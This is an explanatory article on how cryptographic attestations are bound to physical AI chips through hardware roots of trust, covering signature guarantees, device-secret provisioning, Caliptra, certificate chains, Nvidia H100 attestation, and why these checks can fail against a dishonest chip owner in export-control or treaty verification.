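# Binding cryptographic attestations to physical AI chips through hardware roots of trust

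## What a signature proves and what it leaves open

AI accelerators are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments restrict their export, and some researchers hope that states could one day verify an agreement about AI by checking how each side uses them. Both purposes require reliable facts about who has particular chips, where they are, and what they are computing. An attestation is a statement that a device signs with its own secret key, describing its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded. The Prover is the party whose chips are checked, and the verifier is the party that checks the evidence. Binding an attestation to a physical chip means ensuring that only that chip could have signed it. The hardware root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its first secret and first code, is responsible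 for this.

Data-centre operators already rely on attestation. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes cloud operators who check that a machine is genuine and runs the intended software, then grant or withhold privileges based on the result. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Operators like these own the machines and want the check to work.

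Proposals for AI governance would use the same tool to check the chip's owner. CNAS suggests operating licences, under which a chip stops working unless its maker or a regulator renews the licence, and verifiable reports of how much computation a training run used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds checks on how many accelerators a developer has connected. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written with international agreements in mind, describes an extra processor on each device that would back up claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. For export control, the leading idea is location verification, in which servers at known places (landmarks) time a chip's signed replies. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia, the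 leading designer of these chips, would need to make only a firmware update. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the view of James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms by feasibility and found that the ones a treaty would need most are also the least mature. He criticizes policy papers for invoking cryptographic attestation without asking whether anyone can build it or which attackers it would need to withstand.

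### Keys, certificates and nonces

A digital signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a matching secret key and public key. Signing takes the secret key and a message and returns a signature, which is a string of bits. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns true or false. The signer keeps the secret key private and publishes the public key so that anyone can run the verification.

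Most signature schemes hash the message before signing it. A hash function reduces data of any length to a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share an output, or an input that matches an output chosen in advance. In attestation, the chip also hashes its firmware, software or settings and includes the result, called a measurement, in the signed report. The verifier can then compare the measurement with the value for an approved version.

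A public key does not by itself show who owns it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, gives the example of someone who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. A certificate links the key to its owner through a statement, signed by a party the verifier already trusts, that the key belongs to that owner. For an accelerator, the trusted party is normally the maker, which certifies that a long-term device identity key belongs to a particular chip.

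A recorded signature stays valid, so a Prover could replay an old report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a report that includes it. This shows that the device signed the report after receiving the nonce. But as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on remote attestation, the device may have recorded the facts in the report long before then.

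A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's owner. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs offer one, along with attestation reports. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can show that a computation gave a certain result, but not which computer ran it. Researchers are trying to apply these proofs to AI workloads.

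### What the mathematics guarantees

The standard definition of a secure signature goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. It amounts to a contest. The signer generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker may then ask for signatures on any messages, choosing each in the light of the answers so far, as though the signer were a notary who has to sign whatever clients bring in. To win, the attacker must produce a signature that passes verification on a message that the signer never signed. The scheme is secure if every attacker with feasible computing time wins only with negligible probability. Write k for the security parameter, which governs the length of the keys, and (m, s) for the attacker's message and signature. Then for every constant c, once k is large enough,

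Pr[ Verify(public key, m, s) = true, and the signer never signed m ] < 1/k^c.

Cryptographers call this unforgeability under chosen-message attack. It is a demanding condition, because an attacker who forges a valid signature on even one line of gibberish has broken the scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their scheme meets it, assuming nobody can factor large integers efficiently. The three schemes that NIST approves in its standard (RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA) also depend on certain mathematical problems being hard, and NIST does not expect any of these schemes to resist a large-scale quantum computer.

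In this contest, the attacker starts without the secret key and can learn about it only by watching signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an enemy "restricted to using the signature scheme in a natural manner". The contest therefore doesn't cover someone who reads the key out of a chip's memory or bribes a factory employee to get it. That person can sign as the owner would, and verification returns true because the signature is genuine.

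The definition also deliberately does not count getting the real signer to sign a message as forgery, just as passing around an authentic handwritten signature is not forgery. A chip that responds to challenges will sign for whoever can reach it. In a relay, a Prover passes the verifier's nonce to a chip on another continent and returns the genuine reply, which does not contradict the unforgeability theorem. Nor does the theorem guarantee that a signed message is true, so a signed report that a chip was idle all week verifies even if the chip was busy.

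A successful verification shows only that a holder of the key signed the message. A certificate also shows that the maker vouched for the key as belonging to a particular device, and a nonce shows that the holder signed the message after the verifier sent the challenge.

### One company, four claims

Suppose a company has 4,096 accelerators listed in a chip registry, which links each chip's identity to its owner and declared location. The company tells an export-control authority that these chips are in its data centre in Malaysia, and that last month it ran only inference there, using finished models to answer queries and training no new ones. The authority sends out 4,096 nonces and receives 4,096 reports with valid signatures, each containing the right nonce, a certified identity from the registry, an approved measurement and a log of the month's work.

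The company has made four separate claims: which chips these are, where they are, what they computed, and that it used no others. Suppose it has copied the 4,096 secret keys into a file on one ordinary server.

| Claim | What the company says | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips | The registered accelerators signed the reports | A server with a file of copied keys signed them |
| Where | The accelerators are in Malaysia | They are in a country to which export is forbidden |
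| What they computed | Inference only | They trained a large model, and the company invented the logs |
| No others | The company used no further accelerators | It also ran 2,000 that appear in no registry |

All four claims are false, but the signature check gives the same result as if they were true. The server runs the same signing procedure with the same keys, so nothing in its replies could show that the claims are false. Timing the replies would not help if the company has put the server in Malaysia, because the landmarks would measure the distance to that server. Obtaining 4,096 keys may not require 4,096 break-ins either. Some factories generate keys outside the device and copy them in afterwards, so one leak there could expose all of them. Birkholz and colleagues discuss this practice at length.

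If every key had stayed inside its own chip, the authority would know which chips had signed. It would not yet know where they were, because messages to and from a chip can be relayed. Its knowledge of last month's work would be only as reliable as the firmware that kept the log, and a nonce sent this month would not confirm that log. Signatures from registered chips also provide no evidence about accelerators that never sign. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for collecting evidence of what an AI cluster does, similarly covers the checking of declared workloads and leaves the prevention of undeclared compute out of scope.

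### The exclusive-control assumption

The check in the example would have meant something only if no one could use a given secret key outside one particular chip, a condition called the exclusive-control assumption. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of the attestation key, which signs attestation reports and is "controlled solely by the Attester", meaning the device. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), acknowledges that its scheme, like remote attestation in general, works only if the chip can keep its secret key from adversaries. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel argue that people with physical access might extract the key, so they propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint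 of its hardware instead.

The assumption is a claim about hardware because a key is only a number, and the signing algorithm doesn't tie that number to a particular chip. A copy of the key works as well as the original. Whether a copy exists depends on how the factory made and delivered the key, whether the surrounding circuits leak it, whether the firmware has bugs, and what a laboratory could extract by opening the package. NIST warns that an implementation may follow its standard and still be insecure. On the scale that Birkholz and colleagues set out, a minimally protected device relies on its operating system to keep other programs away from the key, and a moderately protected one keeps the key in a TEE. Only highly protected devices use specialised hardware to resist attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or clock, or work out the key from its power consumption.

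Nobody can prove exclusive control of a signing key as Goldwasser and colleagues proved unforgeability. Engineers can only collect evidence for it from design reviews and attempts to break the device, and that evidence applies only to a particular chip model, set of attacks and budget. The assumption may hold for 4,095 chips and fail for one, or hold until somebody publishes a new technique. Signatures made with a copied key still pass verification. A verifier can revoke the key's certificate and refuse it from then on, but must first learn about the copying from a source other than the signatures.

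It also matters who holds the chip. A bank is harmed if it loses its signing key, so it has good reason to follow NIST's instruction to guard it. But an accelerator's key sits in a building that the Prover controls, and the Prover may be the only one who would gain from a copy. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these security features are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Leaving out that protection has been reasonable for most of their customers until now.

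### Three kinds of attacker

How much protection the key needs depends on who might want to copy it. IAPS uses a CNAS classification in which an adversary is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including a company that merely wants to avoid a regulation.

A minimally adversarial party spends little on attacks and is very averse to discovery. The IAPS report gives the example of American technology companies under domestic regulation, for which IAPS thinks basic security measures are enough. A covertly adversarial party, such as an international shell company, will spend substantial resources but still wants to avoid getting caught. The report calls for exceptionally secure software or hardware against such a party. An openly adversarial party, such as a rogue state or its intelligence agency, spends very heavily and does not care who finds out. For these adversaries, which arise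 in treaty verification and the harder export-control cases, the report calls for provable security.

In the Malaysian example, a minimally adversarial company would probably never make the file of keys, because it has little to gain and one talkative employee could ruin the company. The file seems better suited to a covertly adversarial company, since copied keys leave no trace in anything the verifier receives. That company would still have to worry about inspections. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips, which show afterwards that somebody opened them, could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. But tamper evidence would not reveal a key that leaked from the factory.

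Provable security is hard to achieve against an openly adversarial state, because a proof can cover an algorithm or a model of a circuit, but the attacker has the circuit itself. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Against a state that does not mind being discovered, tamper evidence is more useful if the other side can respond before that state benefits from cheating, for example by cutting off its chip supply or leaving the agreement. A state that could finish a forbidden training run between two inspections would have little reason to worry about inspectors finding a broken seal.

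## How a chip gets its secret key and who vouches for it

A seal protects a chip only after the chip leaves the factory, and by then it already has its secret key and usually a certificate for that key.

In many designs, the chip stores one long random number and recomputes its keys from that number every time it starts, instead of storing a finished signing key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a standard known as DICE, calls this number the unique device secret. Anyone with a copy of it can recompute the device identity key on an ordinary server. The assumption that only the chip controls its key therefore depends first on where the number came from.

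### Where the secret comes from

A factory can generate the secret outside the chip and write it in, usually to fuses, which are tiny elements in the silicon that can be switched only once. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a public design guide, describes one such procedure. Before the chip arrives, a controlled facility generates a random secret, derives the matching public key and issues a certificate for that key. The factory then programs the secret into the chip and destroys the source copy. Issuing the certificate in advance keeps certificate-signing equipment out of the factory.

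The weakness is that a verifier has only the facility's word that it deleted the secret. Staff who run the machine that generates the secret, move the file to the factory or operate the tester that burns the fuses could have kept a copy. The Trusted Computing Group's definition of the device secret allows the manufacturer or the owner to know it. A careless or dishonest factory could also burn the same secret into several chips, which would then have identical identities, and a registry would count them as one.

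The chip can instead generate the secret itself. Caliptra is an open design for a hardware root of trust, published by the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation open-hardware project. Under the Caliptra 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), the factory tester sets a request flag while the chip is in its manufacturing state. When the chip next powers up, its permanent start-up code confirms that state, reads 512 random bits from an on-chip generator and passes them to the fuse circuitry. The tester needs to see only a completion flag.

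When a chip generates its own secret, no outside machine has to handle it. Someone could still obtain a copy by exploiting a flaw that makes the generator predictable, or through a debugging port that exposes the secret. The Trusted Computing Group's rules require a chip in debug mode to either refuse attempts to read the device secret or return an unrelated value. Caliptra 2.0 still permits the older method, in which an outside machine writes the secret into the chip's fuses, so a verifier cannot tell how the factory made a chip's secret just from knowing that the chip contains Caliptra.

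Google describes a mixture of the two methods. The chip supplies at least 256 bits of randomness, the factory injects at least another 256, and the chip computes

device secret = KDF(internal randomness, external randomness).

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. A thief needs both inputs to compute the new secret, so neither a leak from the factory nor a weak generator on the chip exposes it, provided the other input stays secret.

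A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives a chip's secret from small manufacturing differences between copies of the same circuit, so the chip doesn't have to store it. PUFs commonly use memory cells, which each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on slight mismatches between their transistors. Most cells settle the same way each time, but temperature, ageing and electrical noise flip a few. A single wrong bit makes a signing key useless, so the chip has to correct these errors.

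The chip prepares for unreliable cells at enrolment, which happens once, normally in the factory. Suppose five cells read 10110 and the chip must protect the secret bit 1. It writes that bit five times, as 11111, and compares the two strings position by position, marking each difference with a 1. The result, 01001, is the helper data, which the chip may store in the open. Months later the third cell flips, and the cells read 10010. The chip compares this reading with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of those digits are 1, so the secret bit is 1. The chip repeats the process for every bit of the secret. Practical designs use more efficient codes than fivefold repetition.

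An outsider who sees the helper data 01001 learns only that the cells read 10110 if the secret bit is 1, or 01001 if it is 0. If the cells are equally likely to read 0 or 1, both cases are equally likely and the helper data reveals nothing about the secret. If the cells read 1 more often than 0, the first case is more likely and part of the secret leaks, so designers use more cells to compensate.

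If the whole of enrolment takes place inside the chip, nobody outside ever holds the secret. But a factory could also have its tester read out the raw cell values, and a saved file of those readings would be as useful to a thief as a saved file of injected keys. "Unclonable" means that nobody can manufacture a second circuit with the same mismatches. The number that comes out of the circuit copies as easily as any other. Axiado, which sells security chips for server boards, says that its implementation of Caliptra relies on a PUF for its device identities. (Software can also measure manufacturing differences between whole GPUs, which is the basis of Tee and Happel's fingerprinting proposal.)

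### How one changed byte changes the key

The device secret would be at risk if ordinary firmware could read it. DICE prevents this with a short sequence at every start. Permanent code in the chip hashes the first piece of firmware, combines that measurement with the device secret, blocks all access to the device secret until the next restart, and hands only the result to the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group gives the calculation as

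first derived secret = HMAC(device secret, H(first firmware)),

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a standard way of mixing a secret into a hash. In Google's version each layer of firmware then repeats the step for the next one:

next secret = KDF(current secret, H(next firmware and its settings)).

Each layer must destroy or lock away its own secret before the next layer starts. The chip also uses each derived secret as the seed for a signing key pair.

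In a small example of this effect, one rule serves as both the hash and the KDF. It adds two numbers, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The hash starts from zero and takes in the firmware one byte at a time. A boot loader made of the bytes 12, 200 and 7 gives 144, then 8,633, then 1,695, which is its measurement. Changing the middle byte to 201 changes the measurement to 5,843. The device secret is 3,021, and the main firmware, which nobody alters, has the measurement 1,282.

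| Step | Original boot loader | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the boot loader | 1,695 | 5,843 |
| Secret the boot loader receives | 866 | 3,202 |
| Measurement of the main firmware | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| Secret the main firmware receives | 6,378 | 688 |

In the second row, for example, 3,021 plus 1,695 is 4,716, whose square is 22,240,656, and dividing that by 9,973 leaves a remainder of 866. The main firmware is identical in both columns but gets a different secret, and so a different key, because the boot loader changed. The altered boot loader cannot calculate 866 directly because the chip hides 3,021 before the boot loader starts running. With numbers this small, it could try all 9,973 possible secrets, but a real device secret has at least 2^256 possible values, too many to search.

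The same property helps if malicious software steals a derived secret through a bug. The maker's patch changes the measurement, so the chip moves to a new secret that the thief cannot calculate. But someone who holds 3,021 itself can, without the chip, compute 1,695, 866, 1,282 and 6,378 from the published boot loader and main firmware, then sign as the approved firmware while the accelerator runs something else. A patch does not stop this, because the new measurement is also public.

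The chip issues its own certificates to show a verifier which firmware it started. Its device identity key signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and measurement. In Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance also includes the chip's debugging state and a hash of the owner's firmware-signing key in the key calculation, so a chip has different keys when debugging is switched on than in normal use.

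The one exception is the code that carries out the first calculation. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers update that code through their own secure process, and such an update does not change the derived secret, so customers have to trust whatever protects that process.

### On the die, on the board, or in the open

The accelerator's maker can put this machinery on the same piece of silicon (the die) as the processor, as Nvidia does in its H100 GPU. Nvidia publishes little about the internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed them in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They conclude that only a security processor on the die can access a device identity key in the fuses. If the board also has a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, both that chip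 and the GPU's own start-up code check the first firmware.

Google relies more on a separate chip. Its Titan security chip is the root of trust for the entire server that houses a TPU v5p, one of Google's own AI accelerators, according to dotmagazine (2026). A separate chip can serve accelerators from several makers, and an operator can choose the chip's supplier. But its signature identifies only the security chip, so the verifier needs further evidence about which accelerator sits beside it. CHIPS Alliance also warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can insert a device between a separate root of trust and the memory it checks, and regards a root of trust inside the processor as much harder to defeat.

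Caliptra is the main attempt to put an open root-of-trust design inside the processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The project publishes its circuit descriptions, firmware, test results and documentation. Independent firms mathematically verify parts of the design, and others audit it. The core takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern process, so cost is unlikely to keep chipmakers from including it in an accelerator.

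There is less evidence on adoption. After Caliptra's launch in 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an article in a chip-industry newsletter, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the technology from suppliers of data-centre chips. By July 2025 the CHIPS Alliance listed firm plans to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud silicon and in AMD's server products. Bryankel describes "broad adoption". None of these accounts names an AI accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra. A conference programme that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published in August lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia in sessions related to Caliptra and its sister project. This shows that the large chip companies are still working on Caliptra, but not that any particular GPU contains it.

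OpenTitan is another open design for a root of trust, and Caliptra uses some of its engineering. According to *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by Trippel, Munjal and other Google and Microsoft engineers, the Caliptra block that tracks whether a chip is in testing, manufacturing or normal use comes from an OpenTitan block. OpenTitan also gives a chip two identities. The silicon's creator vouches for the first, which covers the physical device and its permanent code. The chip creates the second when it gets a new owner, and OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows that owner to vouch for it as well.

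### Certificates, revocation and new keys

A certificate authority, meaning an organisation or the equipment it runs, signs the certificate for a chip's public key. It usually keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, a hardened machine that signs without releasing the key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the factory steps in order. The tester unlocks the blank chip, tests it and moves it to the manufacturing state. In that state, the tester burns in the device secret and the hashes of the keys that may sign firmware. The chip then derives its identity key pair and produces a certificate request containing the public key. The security module checks the request and signs the certificate, and the tester moves the chip to its production state. The chip records these states in fuses, so it cannot return to an earlier one.

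A machine between the chip and the security module could replace the chip's certificate request with one of its own, and the maker would then certify a key that no chip holds. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 of Caliptra did not fully prevent this. In the later procedure, the chip attaches a keyed check value to its request, and the security module verifies that value before signing.

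Who runs the certificate authority depends on who the chip is for. Trippel and colleagues distinguish chips that a company makes for itself, chips that a vendor builds for one customer, and chips for the open market. In the first two cases the owner certifies the identity, either at the factory or when the chips arrive, and in the third the vendor does. An owner who wants to keep counterfeit parts out of its own data centre may prefer to certify the chips itself. But an owner's certificate gives almost no assurance to a verifier who suspects the owner, because the Prover is vouching for its own chips. The Malaysian company, for example, could have certified all 4,096 keys in its file.

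For chips sold on the open market, the vendor's certificates form a chain. The vendor signs a root certificate with its own key. The root certifies intermediate authorities, which certify individual chips. Nvidia's GPUs use this kind of chain. No higher authority certifies the root, so the verifier has to get the root certificate beforehand from a source it trusts.

Google also describes a scheme in which the chip carries no certificate. The manufacturer keeps a database with a hash of every device's public key, and a certificate authority checks the database before issuing certificates on request. Google considers it a drawback that giving the authority the full list reveals how many devices exist. That total would be useful to a body setting up a chip registry, because it sets an upper limit on how many of the manufacturer's chips could be missing from the registry.

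The remedy depends on which secret leaked. If someone steals the vendor's firmware-signing key, the chip can be set to reject it. Caliptra can store hashes of up to sixteen sets of vendor keys, and it has spare fuses that can cancel individual keys after the chip has shipped. Another fuse field holds a version number that stops the chip from accepting older firmware with known vulnerabilities. If a firmware bug exposes a derived secret, the vendor issues a patch and the chip derives new keys. An attacker who has the old secret can still sign as the old firmware until verifiers stop accepting its measurement.

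A leaked device secret is much worse, because the fuses that hold it cannot be changed. The vendor can revoke the chip's certificate, by adding it to a published list or by answering online queries about its status, and verifiers who check will then refuse the chip. Vendors and operators have reason to hesitate because of the cost, since revocation leaves a working accelerator with no usable identity. Trusted Computing Group calls scrapping AI hardware after a failed attestation financially unacceptable, and warns that one faulty signal could lead to the loss of machines worth millions.

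The CHIPS Alliance concedes that the factory identity "is not renewable", but owners can partly make up for this by having the chip burn up to 32 bytes of extra randomness into reserved fuses after delivery. On the next restart, the chip combines this randomness with its device secret to derive a second, local identity. Someone who copied the device secret at the factory cannot calculate the new keys. The owner must still check that the new identity comes from their chip, because that person could use the stolen factory identity to vouch for a forged local identity.

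This protects an honest owner from a dishonest supply chain, but in AI governance the owner is the one who may be dishonest. If the company in Malaysia chose the extra randomness itself, it could copy that too. A verifier would benefit only if its own inspector were present when the chip generated the new value and burned it into its fuses, and recorded the resulting public key. Inspectors would have to do this for thousands of chips, and again whenever a chip ran out of reserved fuses and its owner needed a replacement.

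Engineers are working on easier ways to change a chip's identity. A session in the CHIPS Alliance's 2026 programme covers a method that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own certificates. The device generates a new key pair and a request that binds the new key to the device's existing identity and current firmware. Because the existing identity still has to vouch for the new key, a thief who holds the old key could enrol a false replacement. Early users have to send the requests in vendor-specific messages, but the speakers expect a common format in a later version of the industry protocol for device attestation. Microsoft engineers are presenting another method, which regenerates the whole certificate chain from secrets inside the chip without using many more fuses.

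### When the verifier distrusts the maker

A dishonest vendor could keep copies of the device secrets, certify keys stored on a server rather than in a chip, or sign firmware that reports false measurements, and the certificates would still be valid. A rogue employee with the right access could do the same, and so could a government that can compel the company.

The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud customers get some protection when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because the two would have to collude to deceive the customer. That protection weakens as cloud companies make more of their own chips. If one company designs the accelerators, runs the certificate authority and trains AI models on those accelerators, a regulator that relies on attestation is relying on the company it regulates. Google is close to this position with its TPUs.

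The dispute over Nvidia's H20 shows that attestation can do little for a state that distrusts the vendor. Nvidia designed the H20, a GPU, for the Chinese market under American export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, August 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over "serious security issues". According to the report, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted passage gives no technical evidence.

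A valid attestation from an H20 would have shown only that the chip was a genuine Nvidia product running Nvidia-approved firmware, whereas the regulator's complaint was about what genuine Nvidia products do. To investigate that complaint, China would need to examine the design and firmware, then find some way to confirm that the chips in its data centres match them. Proposals to use the same chips for location checks or operating licences make the suspicion harder to dispel, since they would give Nvidia or the American government some of the powers the regulator complained about.

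An arms-control agreement on AI would raise a second problem, because each state would have reason to fear that the other's chip vendor would help its government cheat, rather than spy. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and to check each other's data centres by attestation. China would receive reports from American data centres, with certificates from an American vendor. If Washington wanted to cheat, it could press that vendor to certify extra keys. A server using those keys could then answer China's challenges while the real accelerators trained a forbidden model. The United States would face the same difficulty with accelerators made in China.

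Open designs deal with part of this, because Chinese engineers can check Caliptra's published code for flaws or hidden functions as easily as American ones can. But the CHIPS Alliance's specification doesn't cover integration of the design at the chip foundry, physical countermeasures or the initialisation of finished chips. Engineers also cannot tell from the code whether a given die was built from it, or what the rest of the accelerator does. The project's four founding companies, all American, decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025, slide deck), so any three of them can carry a decision.

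### Dividing the root between several parties

A natural response is to stop letting one company vouch for everything. The most developed version of this idea is in Petrie and Aarne's (2025) *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which proposes an auditable processor on each accelerator that checks whether workloads follow agreed rules. The processor would accept a change to those rules only if enough stakeholders from an agreed list had approved it. Different kinds of change could need approval from different stakeholders, and an update could alter the approval rules for later updates. Petrie and Aarne also want the design to be open and free of backdoors, with a way for third parties to confirm that a device works as intended.

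The same voting rule could govern certificates. Each of n parties would run a certificate authority, and a chip's identity would count only if m of them had signed it. Forging an identity would then take m colluding parties, while n − m + 1 parties could block a genuine one by refusing to sign. For a fixed n, raising m makes forgery harder but blocking easier. If three of five signatures are required, forging and blocking each take three parties. Two rival states with no trusted third party can prevent either from forging alone only by requiring both signatures, which lets either state block the other's chips.

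Some of the parts for such a scheme already exist. Caliptra requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware, and an inspectorate could take the owner's place. Google's design guide gives a formula that mixes randomness from the chip with randomness from outside. Both sides could contribute randomness to it, so that neither could reconstruct a device secret from its own share.

A second authority's signature on a chip's public key does not protect against an untrustworthy factory if that authority doesn't know where the private key came from. To know, it would need its own staff or equipment it trusts on the production line when the chip creates the key. Even then, it could certify a chip with a hidden circuit unless someone took sample chips apart and compared them with the design.

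Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware needed for a shared root to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had begun when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would have been complete between about the start of 2029 and 2033. Parts that technicians add to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but an attacker could separate them from the accelerator more easily. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sealed enclosure to prevent that.

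## How an Nvidia GPU attests to its identity and firmware

The shared root that Petrie and Aarne describe is still a proposal, and for now Nvidia alone vouches for the data-centre GPUs it sells. The company added the necessary parts over several generations. Nvidia says it introduced authenticated firmware with its V100 GPU, and later designs added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it skips or miscomputes a step). The root of trust moved onto the die with the H100, the main product of Nvidia's Hopper generation.

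Nvidia designed the H100's attestation for companies that rent GPUs in someone else's data centre and do not want the operator to read their data or models. The customer acts as the verifier and does not trust the operator. The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. In AI governance, the Prover may be both the operator and the customer, in which case protecting the customer from the operator does little to restrain the Prover.

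*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, lists three operating modes. With CC-Off, the GPU runs as usual, without the special protections. With CC-On, the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it, blocks most access from the host, and disables its debugging port and performance counters. CC-DevTools keeps the encryption but leaves the counters available to developers for tuning programs. The operator's choice of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets. During that reset, the GPU locks its memory and wipes it before any customer gets access.

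### From power-on to a signing key

Several small processors inside the H100 start one after another. On boards that have a separate security chip, that chip starts first. Next come the Foundation Security Processor, which is the root of trust on the die, the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU, and a security engine called SEC2, which sets up the protected memory. Gu and colleagues took this order from a post by an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum.

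Nvidia ships the firmware for the GPU System Processor with the driver, the CPU software that controls the GPU. The driver places two firmware images in ordinary system memory, where the operator could tamper with them. It then sends the Foundation Security Processor the first image's address, hashes, public keys and signatures. The Foundation Security Processor copies the image into the GPU, checks the signature and lets the image run. That image loads the second one and checks it too. If the operator altered either image in system memory, its check would fail.

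Nertney adds that the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the GPU resets. If this protection works, a measurement taken at start-up stays accurate until the next reset.

Each H100 also has its own device identity key. Nvidia burns the private half into the chip's fuses and keeps the public half. According to Nertney, the company destroys all copies of the private half during manufacturing. That wording suggests the factory injects the key from outside, so a verifier has to trust that no copy survives.

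The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, not its device identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key pair from its fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware. As in the DICE example, a change to that firmware produces a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links the two.

### From challenge to verdict

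The customer can run the checks inside the confidential virtual machine or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The procedure is similar in both cases.

The verifier starts with a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key, and the device identity certificate, which shows that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia part. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the chip-provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. Since an attacker could have compromised the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It then verifies the signatures up the chain and queries an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

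Next, the verifier generates a nonce of at least 128 random bits, and the driver passes it to the GPU. The GPU puts the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key. Nvidia's remote service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects any second request that uses it for the same GPU. Nertney notes that server instances do not share these stored nonces, so it is safer for a verifier to generate its own nonce and check that it appears in the result.

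The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of something such as a piece of firmware or its configuration. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. After checking the report's signature, the verifier uses these version numbers to download a reference manifest for each from Nvidia. The manifests list the permitted values for the records. The verifier also has to check the manifests' own signatures and certificates.

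Outsiders can't easily tell what each record covers. For one of Nvidia's network cards, the ConnectX-8, the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the records by number. One holds the firmware version, the next a hash of the replaceable firmware, and another a hash of the configuration. For the GPU, a user of Nvidia's developer forum had to ask *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The question is reasonable because the driver runs on the CPU while the report comes from the GPU. Part of the answer may be that the GPU System Processor's firmware comes with the driver.

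The GPU fails attestation if any record has a value that the manifests do not permit, but this can happen without tampering. For example, Nvidia warned customers about a repair feature that permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses. A repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and drivers older than a certain version do not recognise the new values. A regulator who treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly accused the owners of repaired GPUs.

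When the checks succeed, the verifier reports a pass. Nvidia's remote service returns the result as a signed token with an expiry time, and the customer can apply its own policy, for example by accepting a mismatch whose cause it knows. The customer then runs a command that sets the GPU to its ready state, after which it accepts computing jobs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes successful attestation as a condition for running programs, but the customer controls this setting. Customers normally have good reason not to send private data to a GPU that failed. A Prover who is also the customer has no such reason, and an outside regulator has no control over the setting.

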